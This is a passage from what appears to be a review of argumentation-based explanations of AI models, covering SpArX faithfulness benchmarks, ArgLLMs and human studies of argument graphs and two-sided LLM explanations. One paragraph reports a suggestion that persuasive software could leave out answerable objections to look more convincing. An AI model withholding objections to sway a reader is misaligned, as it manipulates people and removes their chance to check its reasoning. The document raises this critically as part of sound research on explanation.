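Gₛ cannot be smaller than G because it includes the output neurons. When B is the explanation of A, G is 0 and Gₛ is 7, no matter which of B's hidden neurons is paired with h₁.

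However, Gₛ compares activations, not the edges of the argument graph. In the bank's toy network, merging h₁ and h₂ into H gives a Gₛ of about 0.00128 for the one applicant. In the version where h₁ supports the prediction and h₂ attacks it with equal weight, the merge removes both a reason for and a reason against, yet Gₛ is only about 0.00145. A low Gₛ therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph has kept the model's attacks and supports.

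### SpArX against its baselines

Ayoobi and colleagues measured global faithfulness on three datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Their baseline was Hessian Aware Pruning (HAP), a compression method that removes the parameters a network is least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Compression | Input-output error, HAP | Input-output error, SpArX | Structural error, HAP | Structural error, SpArX |
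|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 20% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Iris | 80% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 0.48 | 0.02 | 9.54 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 80% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 116.20 | 2.34 |
| COMPAS | 20% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 80% | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

SpArX has the lower error throughout, but the structural comparison strongly favors it. Its clustering algorithm, k-means, groups neurons to keep the sum of squared distances between their activations and the group's average small. Structural unfaithfulness is nearly the same sum, with the merged neuron's activation in place of the average. HAP wasn't designed to preserve activations, and Ayoobi and colleagues say that the results don't make SpArX the better compression method. The input-output figures are more informative because the clustering doesn't directly minimize input-output error.

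For local explanations, Ayoobi and colleagues used LIME as the baseline. At 80% compression, SpArX's error was 0.071 on Iris (LIME: 0.321), 0.016 on breast cancer (LIME: 0.162) and 0.008 on COMPAS (LIME: 0.022). The gap was wider on the forest data, where they trained 15 networks with one to five hidden layers. SpArX's error never exceeded 0.0064 at this compression, while LIME's ranged from 0.24 to 0.37.

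These explanations differ greatly in size. For the breast cancer data, LIME gives each of the 30 measurements one weight. The SpArX graph still has two layers of ten merged neurons and 420 edges, so it should fit the network better. SpArX is also slower on large networks, taking 3.3 seconds per explanation on the largest one, compared with 0.16 for LIME. The experiment shows that a fairly large graph derived from the network imitates it better than a short list of weights does, but not which method is more faithful at the same size.

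### The gain from compressing layer by layer

Kim and Lee compared ILLC, their layer-by-layer variant, with SpArX on the breast cancer data at 80% compression. With 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, ILLC reduced input-output error from 0.0131 to 0.0104 and structural error from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

Kim and Lee call the first of these a 26% improvement because they divide the reduction by the new value. Relative to the old value, the reduction is about 21%, and the structural reduction is about 6%. They also report a local fall from 0.0079 to 0.0044 as 79%, but it is about 44% of the old value.

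They also write that ILLC improves both measures for every network size, but in their table of global results, the input-output error is identical to four decimal places in three of the nine networks. Structural error falls in all nine, by between 0.2% and 9%. For local explanations of the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, structural error rises slightly, from 0.5459 to 0.5517.

These results come from one small dataset and have no margins of error. K-means can produce different groups from different random starting points, so repeated runs would be needed to tell whether a reduction of a few per cent is real. The largest improvement was with ten layers of 100 neurons, where input-output error fell from 0.0337 to 0.0137. This is a more promising sign that correcting errors layer by layer can help.

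### Whether the important arguments stay important

Even when a compressed graph has low unfaithfulness, the arguments that matter most in it may not be the ones that matter most in the original network. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues examined this in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, using the Iris, breast cancer, COMPAS and diabetes datasets. They computed attributions on the full network's graph, averaged them within each group that SpArX merges, and compared the averages with attributions on the compressed graph.

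The comparison for arguments used gradients and networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, with a Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orderings) between 0.91 and 0.995 at 10% compression and between 0.82 and 0.93 at 90%. The top of the ranking was less stable. At 90% compression, only about half of the ten highest-scoring arguments stayed in the top ten on three of the datasets, and about three quarters did on Iris.

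Edges did worse. Peacock and colleagues scored them with approximate Shapley values, which take so long to compute that the hidden layers could have only two to ten neurons. On most datasets and at most compression levels, fewer than half of the top ten edges stayed in the top ten. Even at 20% compression, an edge moved on average by about 30% of the length of the ranking, compared with about 33% for two random orderings.

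That last result is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations for the same edges, which were between 0.70 and 0.89. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the correlation ignores the individual scores, but both measures use ranks. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since many edges have no influence on a particular output and a program can list them in any order.

The averaging may also exaggerate the loss. Suppose two hidden neurons are exact copies, and each has an edge to the output with a score of 0.3. SpArX can merge them without changing what the network computes, and the new edge has a score of about 0.6, which the study would compare with the old average of 0.3. Another edge with a score of 0.4 would rank above the pair before the merge and below it afterwards, although nothing was lost. Adding the old scores instead of averaging them would avoid this.

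Peacock and colleagues also tested whether a correction found on the small graph works on the full one. They searched the small graph for edge weights that would give the output a desired strength, then divided each weight equally among the edges that SpArX had merged. In the full graph, the output reached the desired strength in only 2% to 21% of cases, though it usually moved in the right direction. The conversion may cause part of the failure. SpArX averages the weights that enter a merged neuron, so each original neuron should receive the full new weight, but Peacock and colleagues divided it among them. Until a better conversion exists, someone who successfully contests the small graph can't assume that the same correction will change the model's decision.

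### What each attack and support should mean

These error measures compare whole networks, while a user may rely on a single edge. Albini and colleagues therefore ask whether each reason in an explanation corresponds to something in the model, a property called descriptive accuracy. They define three versions for probabilistic classifiers:

- Naive: for every feature in the explanation, at least one change to its value, with the other features fixed, must change the probability of the output.
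- Dialectical: every possible change to a supporter must lower that probability, and every possible change to an attacker must raise it.
- Structural: every edge must match a direct dependency in the classifier.

The dialectical version turns the strict rule for labelling edges in Bayesian classifiers into a test for any explanation. In a graph with intermediate steps, each edge must pass this test with respect to the argument it points to.

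Their example is a small financial classifier with two steps. It first predicts a drop in consumer confidence from currency devaluation, a healthy housing market and negative news. It then uses that prediction and the company's share price trend to predict a problematic external event. When all four features are positive, it predicts both the drop and the event, each with a probability of 0.60.

| Value changed to negative | Effect | Correct edge |
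|---|---|---|
| Negative news | Probability of a drop falls to 0.35 | Supports the drop |
| Healthy housing market | Probability of a drop rises to 1 | Attacks the drop |
| Devaluation | Probability of a drop stays at 0.60 | None |
| Drop in consumer confidence | Probability of the event falls to 0 | Supports the event |
| Share price trend | Probability of the event rises to 1 | Attacks the event |

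SHAP nevertheless gives devaluation a score of +0.03 as a reason for the event, because it averages over combinations of the other features and devaluation matters in some of them. If the housing market were unhealthy and there were no negative news, devaluation would determine whether the classifier predicts a drop. But a reader would be wrong to take devaluation as a reason in the present case.

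Albini and colleagues counted how many reasons from SHAP and LIME fail the dialectical test. They also applied SHAP separately to each step of the multi-step classifiers.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 55% | 50% | One step only |
| Insurance | 79% | 93% | 42% |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 94% | 98% | 78% |
| Lending Club loans | 94% | 99% | 52% |

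Following the classifier's structure helps, but many edges still have the wrong sign or no consistent sign. Albini and colleagues' own method includes only edges that pass all three tests, so it has no violations.

The dialectical test is strict for features with many values. If a higher income always makes repayment more probable, a mid-range income counts as neither a supporter nor an attacker, because raising it would help and lowering it would hurt. Part of the high failure rate may come from this rather than from errors that would mislead anyone.

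Changing one feature at a time also misses reasons that duplicate each other. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with missed payments or a bankruptcy, and outputs the same probability for one as for both. For an applicant with both, changing either alone makes no difference, so even the naive version rejects an explanation that mentions either. An explanation with no reasons passes every version. Descriptive accuracy can show that a stated reason is false, but checking whether the explanation omits an important reason requires a separate test.

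### Two senses in which an ArgLLM is faithful

In an ArgLLM, the arguments, base scores and scoring rule fully determine the verdict. Freedman and colleagues call the verdicts of ITA, their trained version, "faithful, by construction" to these arguments and scores. This is correct, but it covers only how the verdict follows from the arguments and scores.

The guarantee covers only the calculation after the language model has written and scored the arguments. It doesn't establish why the model wrote those arguments or assigned those base scores, or that the model would have given the same answer directly. The graph is an intrinsic explanation of the ArgLLM's verdict, but it would be a post-hoc explanation of the language model's direct answer and would need testing like any other post-hoc explanation.

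Published results show that a model's direct answer can differ from the verdict computed from its arguments. Mixtral rejected the claim about Kepler when asked directly, but its graph accepted it. On TFU, Qwen3-8B's direct answers were five percentage points more accurate than its graphs' verdicts, so the two must have differed on at least 37 of the 750 claims. The number could be much higher, because claims that only the graph got right offset claims that only the direct answer got right. Freedman and colleagues report each method's accuracy but not how often the methods agreed, which would be the simplest test of whether the graph reflects the model.

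In one test, they replaced all the base scores with 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side could affect the verdict. Three supporters and one attacker, for example, give a strength of 0.69 and the verdict "true". Accuracy on TFU fell only from 58.5% to 55.5%, and balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC only from 40.6% to 40.5%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. So the model's leaning seems to show mainly in how many arguments it writes for each side. A user who studies the wording and the scores may therefore not learn why a claim came out as true.

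Another of their tests measured whether an argument keeps its base score when it is rephrased. Scores that the model gave when prompted had a variance of 0.013 between paraphrases, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. Training reduced the variance to between 0.005 and 0.008. Stable scores are desirable, but even perfectly stable scores could be based on something other than the quality of the argument.

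To find out whether the arguments are the model's own reasons, a researcher has to change something and observe the direct answer. For example, the researcher could ask Mixtral to assume that Kepler's works were never controversial, and then ask how likely the ban was. If its estimate didn't change, its direct answer probably didn't depend on the controversy. The researcher could also add to the prompt that an expert believes the claim. If the base scores rose but no argument mentioned the expert, the graph would have omitted a cause of its scores.

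An ArgLLM that fails these tests can still be useful. A bank that adopts the ArgLLM's verdict as its decision can show an applicant exactly how the arguments led to it, but can't present the graph as showing how the language model reasons internally.

### Small enough to read, accurate enough to trust

An ArgLLM's graph can be both small and exact because the difficult computation happens before the graph is built. A graph of a whole neural network has to represent that computation, so shrinking the graph usually makes it less accurate.

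Ayoobi and colleagues call their measure of reading effort cognitive complexity:

Ω = K₁ · K₂ · … · K_d,

where Kₗ is the number of merged neurons in hidden layer l. In their breast cancer network, which started with 50 neurons in each of two layers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Compression | Merged neurons per layer | Cognitive complexity | Input-output error | Structural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
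| 20% | 40 | 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 30 | 900 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 10 | 100 | 0.21 | 2.34 |

Cutting complexity to a sixteenth multiplies the input-output error by about ten. On Iris and COMPAS, the same compression barely increases the error, so no single level of compression suits every model.

The complexity measure is crude. It counts the routes through the hidden layers and ignores the inputs, so a graph with one layer of three merged neurons has a complexity of 3 whether it has four inputs or 52. A chain of 100 layers with one neuron each would have a complexity of 1. Nobody has shown that the measure predicts how hard people find a graph to read.

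Ayoobi and colleagues compressed their small COMPAS network and appear to report how often it still gave the same classification as the original. The figures are 98.32% at 20% compression and 94.60% at 85%, which leaves three merged neurons. If so, the graph that is small enough for a person to read gives a different classification from the original network for about one defendant in 19. That may be acceptable for a general picture of the model, but not for explaining a decision to one of those defendants.

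Even these figures describe the compressed network, not the drawing, which omits the weaker edges. Ayoobi and colleagues did not measure how much omitting them matters, but deleting the same edges from the compressed network and running it again would show this. If the network without those edges gives an applicant 0.52 where the model gives 0.75, the bank should show both numbers or use a larger drawing.

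## How people read argument graphs

Even a graph that matches the model exactly can mislead readers if they weigh its arguments differently from the scoring rule. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether the conclusions people draw from a set of arguments match the results of the formal rules. Most of these experiments use short everyday arguments and don't involve explaining AI outputs.

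### Arguments that recover from an attack

In Dung's framework, an argument regains its full standing once something defeats its only attacker. This is called reinstatement, and it is how the bank error rescues the prediction of repayment in the attack-only loan graph. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested it with sets of three arguments, such as:

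- **A**: Alex's car battery is dead, so the car will halt.
- **B**: Alex's battery is new today, so it works.
- **C**: The garage was closed today, so the battery can't be new.

Twenty people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai rated the conclusion of A on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with B added, then with all three arguments. Over six sets of arguments, the average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B was added and rose to 5.2 when C was added. So people follow reinstatement, but C reversed only about two thirds of the drop in A's rating. By contrast, Dung's framework accepts A as fully in the third case as in the first.

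A second experiment, with 47 people, tested a case on which the grounded and preferred extensions disagree. Suppose the bank has two possible explanations for the missed payments. Either it misfiled them, or the record belongs to somebody with the same name. The explanations exclude each other, but either would remove the objection to the loan. The grounded extension accepts nothing, while every preferred extension accepts the loan. In the experiment, two incompatible defenders restored A about as well as a single defender did, which favours the preferred extension. However, each group had only about two dozen people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

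### Why the recovery is incomplete

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people hold back their own objections until the experimenter raises one, and then start to think of others. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, 2021) tested this idea in three online experiments with 390 volunteers, about a fifth of whom didn't finish. The first experiment repeated the original procedure and confirmed the result, with A averaging 5.61 alone and 5.21 after reinstatement.

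In the second, people saw all three arguments at once, so no objection came as a surprise. Ratings should have been higher if the suggestion were right, but they averaged 5.12. In the third, people first read general versions of the arguments, such as that a closed garage can't change a battery. This raised ratings both before the attack and after the reinstatement, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

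Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think some readers may have pictured a different graph. The claims that the battery is dead and that it works contradict each other, so a reader can assume that A and B attack each other, and that B and C do too. A is not in the grounded extension of that graph.

The original data allow a simpler explanation. Rahwan and colleagues asked another 18 people to rate the conclusion of B, and C lowered their average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. If people still half believe B, its attack on A should keep some of its effect. All four scoring rules compared earlier therefore predict that A recovers only partly, and the published averages allow a rough check of how large the recovery should be. The predictions in the table below come from converting the ratings of A alone and of B into strengths between 0 and 1, applying each rule, and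 converting the results back. They are a new calculation, not figures from the paper.

| | A after B appears | A after C appears | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| DF-QuAD | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic energy | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Logistic, edge weight −1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Euler-based | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.1 |

Quadratic energy comes closest, but every rule predicts a smaller recovery than people showed. Increasing the edge weight doesn't fix this for the logistic rule, since a weight that gives 4.0 after the attack gives only about 4.5 after the reinstatement. The comparison is weak evidence for choosing a rule, because the ratings of A and B come from different people and belief in a conclusion isn't quite the same as the strength of an argument, but it does show how far a displayed score could be from what readers expect. After the attack, DF-QuAD's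 prediction is almost a point and a half below the average reader's rating, and the Euler-based prediction is more than a point and a half above it.

### Arguments that the reader adds

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) let people describe the argument graph as they perceived it. Participants read two dialogues in five stages. At each stage, they reported how much they agreed with the statements, why, and how they thought the statements were related.

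Their answers support two of the additions that turn Dung's framework into a QBAF. People saw positive relations between statements, and defence against an attack couldn't account for these relations, so a graph needs supports. People also used more levels of agreement than "accepted", "rejected" and "undecided", so a graph needs degrees of acceptance. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory and its results indicative.

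How strongly people thought one argument supported or attacked another didn't always closely match how much they agreed with the first argument. Scored graphs that use DF-QuAD can't represent this difference because DF-QuAD has no edge weights.

Participants also disagreed about which statements attacked or supported which, and some weren't sure about relations they had reported themselves. Many of the attacks they added resembled indirect conflicts, in which one argument harms another through a chain of attacks. Suppose the bank denies its error, and the denial has a base score of 0.5 and attacks only the bank error. Under DF-QuAD, the loan's score falls from 0.75 to 0.675. A reader who thinks the denial also counts directly against repayment adds an edge to the graph, which lowers the score to 0.54.

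The most persistent difficulty is that people use what they already know and may not say so. A 2014 experiment by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren compared formal theory with people's judgements of formal arguments written in plain English. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) report in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* that judgements in this experiment matched the theory in most cases, and that the significant deviations seemed to come from implicit knowledge. In early results reported in *Formal Argumentation*, also from a questionnaire of arguments in natural language, participants largely followed the theory, but the subject of the arguments affected which ones they considered justified.

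An argument that is missing from the graph but known to the reader can reverse the verdict. Suppose a loan officer has heard that the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs. The officer in effect adds an attacker of the steady income argument, perhaps with a base score of 0.7. This lowers the strength of the steady income argument from 0.8 to 0.24, and that of the prediction of repayment from 0.75 to 0.47. The officer may apply DF-QuAD correctly and still conclude that the displayed score is wrong.

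This makes the experiments hard to interpret, because a deviation from the theory can mean that people reason differently or that they reason the same way about a different graph. Polberg and Hunter's method of asking people how they think the arguments are related helps separate these possibilities, but it can't recover arguments people keep to themselves. Polberg and Hunter also found that new and correct information doesn't always change people's beliefs, so telling the officer about the bank error may not change the officer's mind.

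### Whether drawing the graph helps

A graph shows which attacks the author intended. Vesic and colleagues tested the effect of showing graphs to master's students at the University of Belgrade who had no training in argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, 57 students saw arguments both as text and as a graph, while 41 saw only the text. Both groups rated the strength of every argument in 16 tasks on a four-point scale.

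The experiment measured how often the students followed five principles:

- Independence: adding unrelated arguments doesn't change how the existing ones rank.
- Anonymity between tasks: two sets of arguments with the same pattern of attacks produce the same ranking.
- Anonymity within a task: arguments in interchangeable positions get equal ratings.
- Void precedence: an argument that nothing attacks ranks above every attacked one.
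- Maximality: an argument that nothing attacks gets the highest rating.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity between tasks | 25% | 64% |
| Anonymity within a task | 72% | 91% |
| Void precedence | 47% | 73% |
| Maximality | 39% | 57% |

The graph helped with every principle, most of all with recognizing the same pattern in two different stories. In one pair, one story has two historians who contradict each other and a layman, and the other has two detectives who contradict each other and a suspect's son. The drawings make the similarity obvious.

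Following these principles does not always show good judgement. Void precedence and maximality ignore base scores, and the loan graph violates both because the bank error has no attacker but a strength of only 0.5, while the prediction of repayment has an attacker and a strength of 0.75. Both kinds of anonymity also require people to ignore differences in how believable the arguments are. Someone who gives a low rating to an unattacked but dubious claim is rating it as a QBAF would. Only independence applies to scored graphs without reservation, and the graph raised compliance with it by 16 points.

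Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, ran a much larger experiment and found no benefit from the graph. They recruited 1,048 people in Britain and the United States, gave each of them one set of three arguments, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Some saw neutral content, in which A says it won't rain, B points to the clouds, and C replies that such clouds don't produce rain. Others saw content meant to provoke a preference for natural things, in which A says natural and laboratory-made water are equally good, B says natural things are healthier, and C replies that the two waters are chemically identical.

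To comply with reinstatement, a person had to rate A above B, and C at least as high as A. Between 10% and 17% of people did so in each of the four groups, and neither the graph nor the content had a significant effect. This is no better than chance, since someone picking all three ratings at random would comply 16% of the time.

Void precedence, which here requires C to have the highest rating, did better. Compliance ranged from 44% to 70% across the groups, compared with 24% for random ratings. The graph again made no significant difference, but the content did, with the water arguments reducing the odds of compliance by about 71%. This was mainly because people rated the reply about chemistry lower than the reply about clouds.

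The reinstatement result does not necessarily contradict that of Rahwan and colleagues, who measured whether A recovers from its own low point. Petrović and colleagues measured whether A ends up above B. In their neutral group without a graph, the average ratings were 2.3 for A, 3.2 for B and 4.1 for C. They suggest that A scored badly because it is a claim with no justification. A QBAF can produce the same order. With base scores of 0.4 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, DF-QuAD gives final strengths of 0.22, 0.45 and 0.50. The experiment by Petrović and colleagues can't show whether C helped A, because nobody rated A alone.

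The two experiments on drawing also differ in how they prepared participants. The Belgrade students had a tutorial and many tasks, while Petrović and colleagues' participants spent 100 seconds on average and received no explanation of the arrows. Petrović and colleagues think that people may need a tutorial before a graph can help them. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), which reports two experiments, supports this, as a short tutorial improved performance on several principles. Graphs again helped with some of the older principles but not with the newly added ones, which included reinstatement. When participants were not shown a graph, drawing one improved their compliance. Like the earlier experiments, those in the 2026 paper test general principles rather than the numbers that a particular scoring rule computes.

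### Small graphs and short answers

The graphs in these experiments are far smaller than those extracted from neural networks. The Belgrade tasks had at most four arguments each. In 2019, Cramer and Guillaume used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, all set in one fictional scenario, and showed people both the text and the attacks. The best predictors of people's judgements were the grounded extension and a definition called CF2, which evaluates each group of mutually attacking arguments separately before evaluating the arguments they attack.

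Some participants used a simpler strategy, which the grounded extension predicted very well. The case with two incompatible defenders in Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment had counted against the grounded extension, so the definition that fits people best may depend on how hard the graph is to read. CF2 fits both experiments, since it also accepts A in that case.

In *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, a thesis from Utrecht University, 127 participants wrote their own explanations of why an argument in a scenario was acceptable. They preferred small explanations that used direct defenders, which are arguments that attack the argument's attackers. For the loan, such an explanation would be "the missed payments were a bank error". This answers the obvious objection but leaves out the steady income, which contributed more to the score than any other argument.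 The difficulty of the task may have affected the results, according to the thesis. The study also didn't cover explanations of rejected arguments, and an applicant who has been refused may want a longer explanation.

A short explanation could reasonably start with one or two sentences and let the reader open the graph. The sentences should come from the arguments with the largest contributions as well as from the direct defenders. If the system shows a graph, it should first explain the arrows with a worked example, then keep the wording of the arguments next to the graph. Nobody in these experiments had to read a graph with hundreds of arguments, so there is no reason to think a tutorial would make one that large intelligible.

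### When the reader expects a different score

A loan officer who expects 0.47 and sees 0.75 can't tell from these two numbers which part of the reasoning they disagree with. The system should show the strength of every argument that matters and how it was calculated, for example "missed payments: 0.6, reduced to 0.3 by the bank error". The officer can then see that they disagree about the steady income, and add the job cuts as an argument. If the officer accepts all the arguments, edges and base scores but still expects a different result, they disagree with the scoring rule.

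In a post-hoc explanation, the rule has to match the model, even if readers expect a different rule. Even for a system that decides by argumentation, popular intuition can't settle which rule is right. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probabilities, yet few reject probability theory for that reason. The researchers still think that a theory of argument should use concepts that come naturally to people. By that standard, reinstatement needs explaining whenever a graph relies on it, because many readers won't assume that an answered objection no longer counts.

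Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software that tries to persuade people may do better to avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer, because an argument doesn't fully recover from an attack. In the loan explanation, that would mean leaving out both the missed payments and the bank error. The applicant would look more creditworthy to the officer, who would have no chance to check whether the bank made a mistake.

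## Whether two-sided explanations help people judge AI answers

A loan officer who sees the steady income but not the missed payments will probably agree with the prediction of repayment more often. That is no help if the officer also agrees more often when the prediction is wrong. Researchers who show people explanations of AI outputs have measured three different outcomes:

- Liking: whether people find the explanation clear, helpful or convincing, or say they trust the system.
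- Following: how often people accept the AI's answer.
- Discrimination: how much more often people accept the AI's right answers than its wrong ones.

Only discrimination shows whether an explanation helps people judge AI answers. A merely persuasive explanation can improve the other two.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose a bank's system makes 100 predictions, of which 70 are right, and loan officers accept 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. They judge 54 predictions correctly, by accepting 42 right ones and rejecting 12 wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates to 80%, they judge 62 correctly, by accepting 56 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Their accuracy has risen by eight percentage points, but they are no better at telling a right prediction from a wrong one.

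Overall accuracy can also hide harm caused by explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

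The groups differed little in accuracy, and those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the groups accepted the AI's answers at very different rates. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Support | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
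|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Language model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

People with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Their overall accuracy was hardly lower because most answers were right, and they accepted nearly all of those. If half the answers had been wrong, their accuracy would have been 69% at the same acceptance rates, compared with 82% for each of the other groups. They also trusted the AI more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 with the article) and took 25 seconds per answer instead of 46.

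Irons and colleagues designed the explanations in this experiment to be one-sided. They prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes generated arguments against a wrong one. Participants had read that "a different AI will check the answer", so their trust was more reasonable than the results suggest. They also couldn't see the article, so the experiment doesn't show how people use an explanation when they can check it against a source. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give reasons both for and against an answer.

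### Two-sided text on exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, supplied the answers.

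Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everybody saw the same four problems and four more that the researchers drew at random. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of their basic pay. There were 25 people in each of five conditions:

- The AI's answer alone.
- The answer with its reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before answering.
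- The answer with a summary of that trace by another model.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both the one-sided and the two-sided explanations after seeing the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy | Rated helpful |
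|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 72.4% |

(The accuracies don't quite follow from the acceptance rates, apparently because Palod and colleagues calculated them from slightly different sets of judgments.)

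With the two-sided explanation, participants accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as with no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than the two-sided one did, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with a two-sided explanation than with no explanation. The paper says no other type of explanation did this, but its figures show that summaries of the reasoning trace did too. With summaries, people accepted 66.0% of right answers, up from 60.4% with no explanation, and 51.0% of wrong ones, down from 54.2%. The full trace also improved both rates, though it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

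A similar problem affects the paper's main measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the paper's table, all four kinds of explanation reduced it, from 47.3% with no explanation to 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. Yet Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation reduced it. At least on these numbers, their description of one-sided explanations and reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative is too harsh.

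Participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. These ratings, in the last column, had little to do with how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. One-sided explanations were rated much higher than the others, although another model had written them afterwards and they didn't describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers. Reasoning traces were rated lowest, but participants who saw them were as accurate as those who saw two-sided explanations.

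### How much 25 people can show

The paper's results section gives no margins of error or significance tests. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so by a rough calculation, the difference between two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

| Two-sided explanation compared with | Difference in wrong answers accepted | Margin | Difference in accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
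| No explanation | −7.3 | ±14 | +6.6 | ±10 |
| One-sided explanation | −11.1 | ±14 | +2.1 | ±10 |

All four differences are within their margins of error, so the experiment doesn't establish that two-sided explanations are better than one-sided ones or than none. The real margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats all judgments as independent even though each person made eight and half of all the judgments concerned the same four problems. One unusually convincing explanation could have shifted the results for a whole condition.

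Palod and colleagues had 25 people per condition. If the true difference in wrong answers accepted were 7.3 points, a new experiment would need about 180 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The results for subgroups are even less reliable. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Accuracy among those who might have solved it was highest with the two-sided explanation, at 64.0% against 47.4% with no explanation. For those who couldn't solve it, reasoning traces did slightly better than the two-sided explanation (58.9% against 56.7%). Those who said they knew the answer were right only 61.5% of the time with the two-sided explanation, against 80.0% with no explanation. This could mean that objections make people doubt themselves when they were right to be confident, but the 61.5%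 may come from very few judgments, since 8 correct out of 13 would give the same figure.

### What the objections looked like

The two-sided explanations came from a prompt and used no argument graph, base scores or scoring rule. The prompt allowed up to 250 words for each side, so a two-sided explanation could be twice as long as a one-sided one. Some of the effect of the two-sided explanations may come from their extra length rather than the objections.

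In one published example, the AI correctly gives the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The supporting text shows the calculation, which uses a symmetry argument to remove the awkward part of the formula and integration by parts to evaluate what remains. The opposing text lists mistakes somebody might make, which are misapplying the symmetry argument, getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of one half.

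The AI hadn't made any of these possible mistakes, and similar warnings would fit almost any answer. Mixtral's objection to the claim about Kepler, that precise records were lacking, was equally unspecific. A reader could take the lack of a specific objection as a sign that the answer was right. That sign would be useful only if the model identified real mistakes when the answer was wrong, and Palod and colleagues didn't report how often it did.

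Measuring whether the objections to wrong answers identified real errors would separate two possible reasons for the result. If they did, a better model should produce better explanations. If the objections were equally vague for right and wrong answers, they could only have made people more cautious in general, and the apparent improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones would have to come from the supporting text or from chance.

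### When the AI is usually right

Half of the AI's answers in the exam experiment were wrong. Palod and colleagues chose this error rate so that people who accepted every answer would do badly. Most systems in everyday use are presumably right more often, which changes the comparison. The figures below apply the experiment's acceptance rates to more accurate systems.

| Share of AI answers that are right | 50% | 70% | 90% |
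|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 64% | 71% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| Accept everything | 50% | 70% | 90% |

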